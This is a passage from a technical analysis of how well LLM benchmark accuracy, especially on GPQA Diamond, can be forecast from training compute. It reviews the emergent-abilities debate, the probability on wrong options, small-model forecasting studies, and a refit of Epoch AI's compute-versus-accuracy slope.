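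*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent jumps in ability to scoring rules that make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose that as models grow, their chance of getting each digit of a sum right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. If the answer has five digits and only a perfect answer counts, accuracy is that chance to the fifth power (treating the digits as independent), so it rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong digits for the same models falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

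To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by the number of corrections each answer needed, and most of the suddenness disappeared. When they used more test problems, they found that even the small models had some success under the strict rule. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed jumps came from two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading. The GPT-3 family also had only four sizes available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so any steep stretch of an S-curve between those two would look like a leap.

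GPQA Diamond also has all-or-nothing scoring, and many of its questions take several steps to solve. If a model has to get every step right, steady progress on each step can produce a slow start followed by a rapid rise in accuracy, as with the five digits.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answer improved among small models whose accuracy was still near chance. But the paper called scoring an incomplete explanation, because accuracy also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. The falling loss also didn't predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the new measures did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

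Du and colleagues provided a more direct test. In their models, accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 25% until pretraining loss fell below roughly 2.2, and then climbed gradually. The probability of the correct option is a continuous measure, so on the scoring explanation it should have risen smoothly from the start, yet it showed the same threshold. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so that lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to remove jumps from the results of LaMDA, a Google model. In Du's experiment it did improve before the threshold, but a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options 25% scores

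$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

and the early improvement never got past that value. The models had only become less confident in their guesses.

With the loss law, a threshold in loss becomes a threshold in compute:

$$C^* = \left(\frac{\lambda}{2.2-E}\right)^{1/\eta}$$

Accuracy starts to rise only at $C^*$ and then climbs gradually, much like the lower half of an S-curve. Below $C^*$, the loss falls predictably, but accuracy is almost no help in predicting how larger models will do, so only results from above $C^*$ give a trend to extend. The value 2.2 applies only to Du's training text and tokenizer, and finding it required models on both sides of it.

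Newer work suggests that individual skills really can arrive suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, the models split into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't. The split also appeared in continuous measures of loss. The odds of learning the skill rose continuously with model size, so a researcher who trains only one model of each size may see a sharp jump that is partly due to chance.

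Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside such models, using ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all of those with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. The moment of learning was unpredictable, though it came earlier on average in larger models. When a model learned the task, the probability it gave to the correct token jumped, so the scoring rule can't be responsible. The model's attention had changed. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on to make a prediction. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the skill at once.

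Benchmark accuracy can rise smoothly even if models acquire each skill abruptly. A 12-point gain on GPQA Diamond is 24 more correct answers, which requires mastering about 32 new questions because guessing already gets a quarter of them right. If those questions depend on different skills, which models acquire at different levels of compute, accuracy will rise gradually. It would jump if many questions depended on one skill, such as the ability to follow the answer format. This is an extrapolation, because Baherwani's largest models are about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and copying a sequence is very different from answering graduate physics questions.

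The dispute remains open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested in October 2026. On either view, it is reasonable to expect the S-curve for a benchmark that mixes many kinds of question, provided that some models already score above chance.

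### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which better models of loss would not solve. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation of accuracy step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. Dividing this by the total probability of the available options gives the correct answer's share. The model gets the question right if no other option has a larger share.

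Each of these steps makes performance harder to predict from compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the initial probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting the probability to a share of the total for the available options reduced that figure to 40%. Converting the shares to right or wrong weakened the relation further.

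This is because the later steps also depend on the wrong options. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.5. The next table shows four models, in order of training compute, on an invented question whose correct answer is A. The probabilities don't add up to one, because each model also gives some probability to text that is not an option.

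| Model | A (correct) | B | C | D | A's share of the options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 29% | wrong |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 33% | wrong |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 42% | wrong |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 48% | right |

From model 1 to model 3, the probability of the correct answer almost quadruples, but accuracy doesn't change. Then a gain of only 0.05 turns a wrong answer into a right one, because the probability of B happens to fall. Even a law that perfectly predicted the column for A would not be enough to predict when this happens.

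An early rise like B's is common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the correct and incorrect options generally gain probability together as compute increases, perhaps because larger models get better at recognising what an answer should look like. But among questions where the correct answer has the same probability, the probability on the wrong options can differ by several orders of magnitude. GPQA's wrong options, which were written to be plausible, may be especially troublesome.

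Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't cancel over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. They suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether such trends would extend reliably to larger models. Their argument is strong against predicting accuracy from the correct answer's probability alone, but weaker against fitting a curve directly to accuracy. Such a curve already includes the average effect of the wrong options and requires only that this effect change smoothly. In practice, the change is not perfectly smooth. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws for benchmark scores as substantially noisier and less reliable than those for loss.

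Epoch AI's way of running GPQA Diamond reduces the problem somewhat, because it scores the model's written answers and averages over repeated runs, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues counted only the option with the highest probability. If the four models in the table picked letters at random in proportion to the options' shares, their average scores on the question would be about 0.29, 0.33, 0.42 and 0.48, instead of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The score would no longer jump from 0 to 1, but it would still depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Although model 2 gives the correct answer twice the probability that model 1 does, its expected score is only four or five hundredths higher, because B's probability has also doubled.

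## Controlled experiments: predicting a large model's accuracy from small ones

The cleanest way to learn how accuracy depends on compute is to vary compute and hold everything else fixed. Researchers train a series of small models with the same architecture, training text and tokenizer, and fit a curve to their scores. They then extend the curve to a larger model that they left out of the fit, and compare the prediction with the model's actual score. This comparison is needed because a flexible curve can fit every small model closely and still predict the large one's score badly.

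Models from different developers differ in training text, post-training and much else, so a line fitted to their scores mixes the effect of compute with the effects of these other differences. Training every model with the same recipe removes most of these differences, but few groups can afford to do this with large models. Apart from Meta's, the forecasts below are for models trained with at most 3% of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts also cover only pretraining, and none is for GPQA Diamond.

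### Averages are easier than single tests

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three different collections of web text. Loss was cheap to predict. Five small runs gave the loss of a model that took 300 times as much compute, to within 0.7%. For accuracy, they averaged the error rate over 17 tasks and fitted it to the loss:

$$\text{Err} = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

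Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and $k$ and $\gamma$ set how far and how fast errors decline as the loss falls. In this formula each further drop in loss raises accuracy more than the last, so it describes the lower part of an S-curve but not the flattening near maximum accuracy.

The accuracy fit needed one more model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and was then extrapolated to a run that used 20 times the compute of all the fitted runs combined. The forecast of the average error rate was off by a relative 0.05% for one training dataset and by 0.14% and 2.9% for the other two, so the first result was probably partly luck. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the fit, that 0.05% error rose to 10.6%.

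Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate than forecasts of the average across tasks, where errors in opposite directions cancel. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a prediction that is off by 80% is off by 24 percentage points. The single-task errors are the relevant ones for a claim about one benchmark, such as Epoch AI's.

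In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict accuracy on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of text. The sixteen models together took 5.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train. The researchers used them to predict the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which together took about a hundred times as much compute.

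The forecast used a separate loss for each benchmark. This task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer, divided by the length of that text. A Chinchilla-type formula first predicted task loss from the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and a logistic curve then converted task loss to accuracy. Across eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger.

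The errors behind those averages varied widely between tasks. On MMLU, both forecasts were within 0.6 points. On ARC Challenge, the smaller target answered about 61% of the questions correctly, but the forecast was about 51%. Much of that error came from the first step, which overestimated the task loss by 7%. The second step can amplify small errors in loss. At the steepest point of the fitted HellaSwag curve, an error of 0.01 in task loss shifts the accuracy forecast by 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 on the MMLU curve.

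Some of these errors can be anticipated. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss of their largest ladder model varied between successive saved versions. Tasks with more variation tended to have larger errors in the step from loss to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82. The researchers also found inconsistent results on tests with few questions, such as OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions compared with GPQA Diamond's 198.

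### One step or two

A two-step forecast can introduce error at each step, so Krajewski and colleagues left out the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute, using the formula for $-\ln Q$ given earlier. They fitted it to runs from 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

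Bhagia's group had also tried predicting accuracy in a single step, with average errors above 30 points. The number of fitted constants may explain why their result conflicts with Krajewski's. Their one-step formula had seven constants, fitted to only sixteen finished models. Krajewski's has two, because it holds the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and the fit used dozens of training budgets. I would conclude only that a direct fit works if the formula is simple and there are many runs.

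A two-point error is also hard to judge without knowing how far the forecast extrapolated. A 6.7-fold increase in compute is about 0.83 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At Epoch AI's slope, it would add 10 points, so a two-point error is a fifth of that gain. Bhagia's target models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run. A four-point error over that range is arguably the better result, though the benchmarks were different.

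Meta made the longest extrapolation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta's researchers used training runs of 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to forecast the flagship model's score on ARC Challenge. The flagship used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of the largest of those runs. The researchers fitted a line relating compute to the log-probability of the correct answer, then an S-curve relating that log-probability to accuracy. The forecast was only slightly too low.

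The forecast is impressive, but the test was less controlled than it looks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also used the older Llama 2 models to fit the S-curve, and these had different training text and a different tokenizer. The largest of them was trained with about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute, so the S-curve was extrapolated over a much smaller range of compute than the factor of 3,800 suggests. The flagship's accuracy on ARC Challenge was also easier to forecast because it was so high. It scored 96.9% after post-training, and an S-curve is so flat near the top that even a sizeable error in the log-probability hardly changes the predicted accuracy. A benchmark on which the flagship scored 50% would have been a harder test, but the paper shows a forecast only for ARC Challenge.

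### Forecasting the rest of a training run

The neural network that Hu and colleagues built solves a different problem. It uses a model's accuracy during the first 20% of training to forecast accuracy over the remaining 80%, with an average error of 1.99 points. Someone deciding whether to begin a large run would have to complete a fifth of it before getting a forecast.

Most of the network's advantage comes from seeing that early part. When Hu's group removed the token-level losses and kept only the accuracy history, the network retained about 90% of its improvement over the logistic law. The forecasts are useful for choosing between runs already under way. Given two runs with different settings, the network identified the one that ended up better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law.

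Their MMLU results show that a low prediction error can be misleading. The logistic law missed by 3.6 points, but always guessing the average MMLU score from the training data would have missed by only 3.9. Most of the models had a billion parameters or fewer and probably scored close to chance, and almost any method predicts well when scores vary so little.

| Study | Compute behind the fit | What it predicted | Form of the curve | Error |
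|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | 2.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in total | Average of 17 tasks at 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Loss law, then exponential | 0.05–2.9% of the error rate |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Runs of 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup>, plus Llama 2 | ARC Challenge at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Line, then S-curve | Slightly too low |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 5.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> in total | 8 tasks at 1.6 and 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Task-loss law, then S-curve | About 4 points |
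| Krajewski and colleagues | Runs of 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 12 tasks at up to 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Direct from compute | 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of each run | 66 tasks over the rest of the run | Neural network | 1.99 points |

### Why many tasks follow no simple curve

The successes above come from selected tasks. Gadre's group began with 46 and kept the 17 on which at least one model of 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 points. That filter is sensible for measuring a trend, but it leaves unknown how common such trends are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tasks and found that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On others, accuracy fell as models improved, rose and then fell, or varied too widely to show a trend.

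Part of the disagreement is about what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues required accuracy to be nearly linear in the transformed loss, and they classed an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. Bhagia and colleagues would fit a logistic curve to the same task and count it as a success if some of their models were already on the rising part. Both definitions are reasonable, but the stricter one is the relevant one for someone with only small models.

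The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. To compare models trained on different text, researchers must measure every model's loss on the same sample. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the sample was C4. When the sample was computer code, the C4 models seemed far more accurate at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the sample reversed which collection looked better. This problem disappears if all the models are trained on the same text, which *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) treats as the main condition. The paper cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which the relation between loss and capability held across changes of scale, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stayed fixed.

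Even with shared text, details of the setup can change whether a trend appears. Lourie's group compared Gadre's results with those of a second project on the same tasks. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in the second project, which used more answer options and different prompts. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend appeared in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range.

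The 39% figure describes small models in one project's setup, under a strict definition, so it doesn't estimate how often scaling fails in general. Some of the missing trends would presumably emerge with more compute. Still, the figure shows that a good fit on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good fit on another. Krajewski and colleagues found the same limit when they retrained their models on C4 alone. The curves for general question answering still held, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

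### The missing start of the GPQA Diamond curve

GPQA's creators chose questions that clever non-experts could not answer, so weak models should score at chance, about 25%. A series of small models would then show no trend to fit. Their scores would be equally compatible with a curve that starts to rise at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and one that starts at 10<sup>25</sup>.

Noise also hides the first part of the rise. At 25% accuracy, the standard error on 198 questions is 3.1 points, so a model has to score about 31% before it is clearly better than guessing. Krajewski's group used a similar threshold, discarding all runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because their scores were too erratic. On GPQA Diamond, that would exclude runs scoring below 30%.

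Meta's smallest Llama 3 model gives a rough idea of the compute needed to get past that line. It has 8 billion parameters and scored 32.8% on GPQA after post-training. If Meta trained it on all 15 trillion tokens of its training text, the run took about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is 120 times the largest run in Krajewski's fit and nearly twice Bhagia's larger target. Meta used far more text than the best split of compute between model size and text calls for, so that the model would take less compute to use. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best split would have reached the same loss with about half the training compute. Even then, the smallest useful model in a GPQA Diamond ladder would need about as much compute as Bhagia's larger target.

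Bhagia and colleagues ran into a milder form of the problem. Their main results use ranked classification, in which the model never sees the options together. The tester computes the probability of each answer's text separately and picks the answer with the highest probability. Small models can do this, but in the usual multiple-choice format, where the model reads all the options and gives a letter, performance stays at chance until models have several billion parameters.

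To see what happens in between, the researchers tracked their two target models through training. Multiple-choice accuracy started at chance, rose sharply, then grew steadily. For each model, the sharp rise came at about the same time on every task, near step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Based on the tokens per step, that is about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, but the figures are close, and a simultaneous rise on all tasks seems to reflect learning to handle lettered options more than acquiring knowledge. Every model on the ladder was trained with far less compute than this.

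They then fit the curve to saved versions of the target models themselves, from after the jump. This predicted final MMLU accuracy to within 0.4 points, but it required training one model halfway and the other a quarter of the way, so the forecast now took a lot of compute. The same could be done for GPQA Diamond, but only by starting a very large run without knowing what score to expect.

### Using the probability of the correct answer

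The probability of the correct answer can rise while accuracy is still at chance, so both Meta and Bhagia's group used it as a proxy for accuracy. Another possible proxy is general loss on web text. A third, which Bhagia's group called task cross-entropy, accounts for the wrong options by using the correct answer's share of the probability among all the options. The table gives each proxy's error, in percentage points, in forecasting the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter target model.

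| Benchmark | Questions | Task loss | Loss on C4 web text | Task cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

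General loss has the lowest average error, but Bhagia and colleagues prefer task loss because it does best on the two largest tests, where chance affects the results least. They also suspect that general loss works partly because the web text resembles some of the tasks, which may not be true of a new benchmark, especially one with graduate-level physics questions.

Task cross-entropy predicts accuracy less well than expected, given that it accounts for the wrong options, a known source of error. A model's actual task cross-entropy converts to accuracy more precisely than its task loss does, and on average the two are about equally predictable from parameters and tokens. But task cross-entropy varies over a very narrow range, so converting a predicted value to accuracy magnifies small errors. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a task cross-entropy of 0.69 corresponds to guessing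 and 0.65 to 83% accuracy, so an error in the second decimal place can make the accuracy forecast badly wrong.

For GPQA Diamond, small models could show how the probability of the correct answer grows with compute, but converting that probability into accuracy requires some models that already score above chance. Meta used Llama 2 for this step in its own prediction. Testers also let models reason at length before answering, which makes it unclear which text's probability to measure. Measuring the probability of the correct option straight after the question would leave out the reasoning that the benchmark is partly meant to test. Krajewski and colleagues raise the same difficulty for written code and exact-match answers, and count avoiding it as an advantage of fitting accuracy directly.

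### A slope within one family

The finished Llama 3 models provide the closest thing to a controlled result on GPQA because they share most of their training recipe. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists their scores under GPQA without specifying the Diamond subset. The compute figures below assume that the two smaller models were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA score |
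|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 32.8% |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 46.7% |
| 405 billion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 51.1% |

Accuracy rises by 18.3 points from the smallest model to the largest, over 1.72 tenfold increases in training compute, which gives a slope of 10.6 points per tenfold increase. Sampling noise alone gives that slope a standard error of 2 to 3 points, depending on how many GPQA questions Meta used, so it is consistent with Epoch AI's slope of 12. The slope is 14.8 points between the two smallest models and 5.6 between the two largest, but with only three noisy scores, this apparent slowdown could easily be chance.

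The models in this comparison differ in more than training compute. Meta used the flagship to improve the smaller models during post-training, which probably raised their scores and made the slope shallower. The smaller models were also trained on far more text per parameter, about 1,900 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model compared with 39 for the flagship. The flagship was close to the best split of compute between parameters and training data, so some of its lead may come from using compute more efficiently, which would make the slope steeper.

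## Comparison of released models: GPQA Diamond accuracy against training compute

The Llama 3 slope of 10.6 points comes from a single developer's models. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), published by Epoch AI, compared many developers' models on GPQA Diamond and is the source of the 12-point slope. Below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where that slope doesn't apply, most models scored close to chance, or lower because of formatting failures.

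Denain also looked at MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. Accuracy there rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, but the scores varied much more widely around the trend.

### The models behind the slope

Epoch AI's data table lists 48 GPQA Diamond results, for models released between June 2023 and October 2024. Every model received essentially the same prompt, but the temperature ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, and the models ran on several different hosts. Only 20 of the 48 have a compute estimate:

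| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 32% |
| Yi-34B | Nov 2023 | 6.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 16% |
| Llama 3-8B | Apr 2024 | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 30% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | May 2024 | 7.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6% |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | Jan 2024 | 8.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 21% |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 25% |
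| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 43% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Feb 2024 | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 29% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 35% |
| DBRX | Mar 2024 | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 30% |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 38% |
| Hermes 2 Theta Llama-3 70B | June 2024 | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 37% |
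| Llama 3-70B | Apr 2024 | 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 38% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 45% |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 34% |
| GLM-4 | June 2024 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 36% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 42% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 51% |

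The five highest scores in the full table all belong to models without a training compute estimate. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70% and o1-mini 61%. The later versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 58%, and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56%. GPT-4o, at 49%, also has no estimate. The line therefore describes only models whose developers disclosed enough to estimate their compute, and these were not the best models in late 2024. If the missing models used far more compute than Llama 3.1-405B, including them would extend the line to the right. If they used about the same amount, something other than training compute was raising scores.

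Some of the estimates are also quite indirect. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from a report that training cost less than €20 million. It assumed a price of €1.90 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation:

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{1.9} \times 3{,}600 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.30 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

GLM-4's developer said it used ten trillion tokens, but its parameter count of 200 billion is a guess. Epoch AI says this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The same pretraining run can also appear at two places on the horizontal axis. Hermes 2 Theta is another company's fine-tuned version of Llama 3-70B, yet the table gives the two models 6.3 and 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

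### Refitting the line

Anyone can fit a line to the table. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is

$$\frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, $y_i$ is its accuracy in percent, and the bars mark averages. For the 14 models at or above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the numerator is 12.63 and the denominator 3.25, so the slope is only 3.9 points per tenfold increase. For all 20 models it is 10.8. Small changes in which models go into the fit make a large difference:

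| Scores in the fit | Models | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a compute estimate | 20 | 10.8 | 3.2 |
| The same, with scores below chance raised to 25% | 20 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| At or above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 14 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| The same, without Llama 3.1-405B | 13 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| The same, without DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 12 | 9.1 | 3.4 |

The second row shows that formatting failures account for about three points of the slope in the first. Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where formatting is less of a problem, the slope depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B. Without it, a model's compute barely predicts its score. The two DeepSeek models reduce the slope because they scored well with little compute.

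The 95% interval for the slope of the 14-model fit runs from about −3 to 11, just below Epoch AI's slope of 12. The two fits probably use different models. Denain mentions DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, none of which is in the table, which stops in October 2024. A few newer models could easily account for the difference. Adding two hypothetical models, each trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and scoring 65%, would raise the slope from 3.9 to 11.9, because points far from the average compute have the most influence on a fitted line.

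The refit therefore shows how much the 12-point slope can depend on a few models at the edge of the chart, but it doesn't refute that slope. Accuracy also follows compute only loosely, with the 14 scores typically about six points away from the line fitted to them. The choice of questions would explain gaps of at most three or four points, so models with the same training compute must differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

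MATH Level 5 is worse in this respect. Twelve models in Epoch AI's table have both a score on it and a compute estimate. Fitting a line to them gives a slope of 10.5 points with a standard error of 7.4, which is compatible with the published 17 points but also with no effect. The models' scores typically differ from the fitted line by about 15 points.

### Slopes within Meta's families

Comparing models from one family removes many of these differences. The table contains two useful pairs: Llama 3-8B with Llama 3-70B, and Llama 3.1-70B with Llama 3.1-405B. The models in each pair ran on the same host with the same settings, but the two pairs ran on different hosts.

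| Pair | Increase in compute | Gain in accuracy | Slope | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 11-fold | 8 points | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 4.8-fold | 6 points | 8.8 | 7.3 |

The standard errors are calculated as if the two scores in each pair were independent, which overstates the noise somewhat. Even so, the second pair is nearly useless on its own. Its 4.8-fold increase in compute is only 0.68 of a tenfold step, so dividing the six-point gain by 0.68 to get the slope magnifies the error in the gain. The weighted average of both pairs is about 8 points per tenfold increase, with a standard error of about 4, so a slope of zero is unlikely, but 4 and 12 are both plausible.

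Llama 3.1-8B could extend the second comparison, but Epoch AI, which measured it at 25%, listed no compute estimate. If it took 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, like its predecessor, the slope from 8B to 405B would be 15.1 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 10.6 using Meta's own scores. Both sources put the 405B model at about 51%, so the 4.5-point difference in slope comes entirely from the 8B model, which Meta put at 32.8%. Meta's figure may not be for the Diamond subset, and Epoch AI's score of exactly 25% may reflect some badly formatted answers.

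### Biases that more models would not remove

Noise shrinks as researchers add models, but some errors push the slope in the same direction however many models there are.

Newer models tend to use more compute, and they also benefit from better data and training methods. A line fitted to compute alone credits compute with both. If the gains simply add up, the fitted slope is

$$\text{fitted slope} = \beta + \gamma\,\delta$$

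Here $\beta$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute with methods held fixed, and $\gamma$ is the gain per year from better methods with compute held fixed. $\delta$ is how many years later, on average, models with ten times the compute are released. If methods add 10 points a year and models with ten times the compute arrive half a year later, five points of the fitted slope come from better methods.

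The 14-model fit doesn't have this bias. GPT-4 has the second-largest compute estimate but is the oldest of the 14, and $\delta$ is slightly negative, at about −0.07 years. Adding release date to the regression raises the compute slope from 3.9 to 4.8, with a standard error of 2.6. In a chart that extends into 2025, $\delta$ may well be positive, and some of the difference between 4 and 12 points would then come from progress in methods that coincided with larger training runs.

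Errors in the compute estimates have the opposite effect. If we overestimate a model's compute, its point moves right without moving up, and if we underestimate it, the point moves left without moving down. Random shifts of this kind spread the points out horizontally and make the line flatter:

$$\text{fitted slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{V-e^2}{V}$$

$V$ is the variance of the estimated log compute, which is 0.25 for the 14 models, and $e$ is the typical error in an estimate, in base-10 log units. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the models' true compute or scores. GPT-4's interval implies that $e$ is about 0.22, or a factor of 1.7. If every estimate were that uncertain, a true slope of 12 would appear as 9.6. For the same slope to appear as 3.9, the typical error would have to be a factor of 2.6. That is hard to believe because most developers in the table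 published their parameter and token counts, so this bias alone cannot explain the low slope.

A third problem is compute that doesn't appear in a model's own training budget. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI notes that Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that Flash therefore implicitly includes the teacher's training compute. It left the compute column for Flash blank. Other developers use a large model to write training text for a small one, and the cost can exceed that of training the small model. Writing a trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about

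$$2 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{12} \approx 8.1 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

because producing a token takes only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a seventeenth as much. Counting only the training makes the small model look extraordinarily efficient. If mostly small models get this help, the left end of the chart is too high and the line too flat.

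There is no obviously correct way to count a teacher model's training compute. If a developer uses one large model to improve ten small ones, adding the teacher's full training compute to each small model's total would count the same operations ten times. But leaving the teacher out entirely implies that another developer could build the small model with the listed compute, which is true only if that developer can also use the teacher.

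### A regression on 809 models

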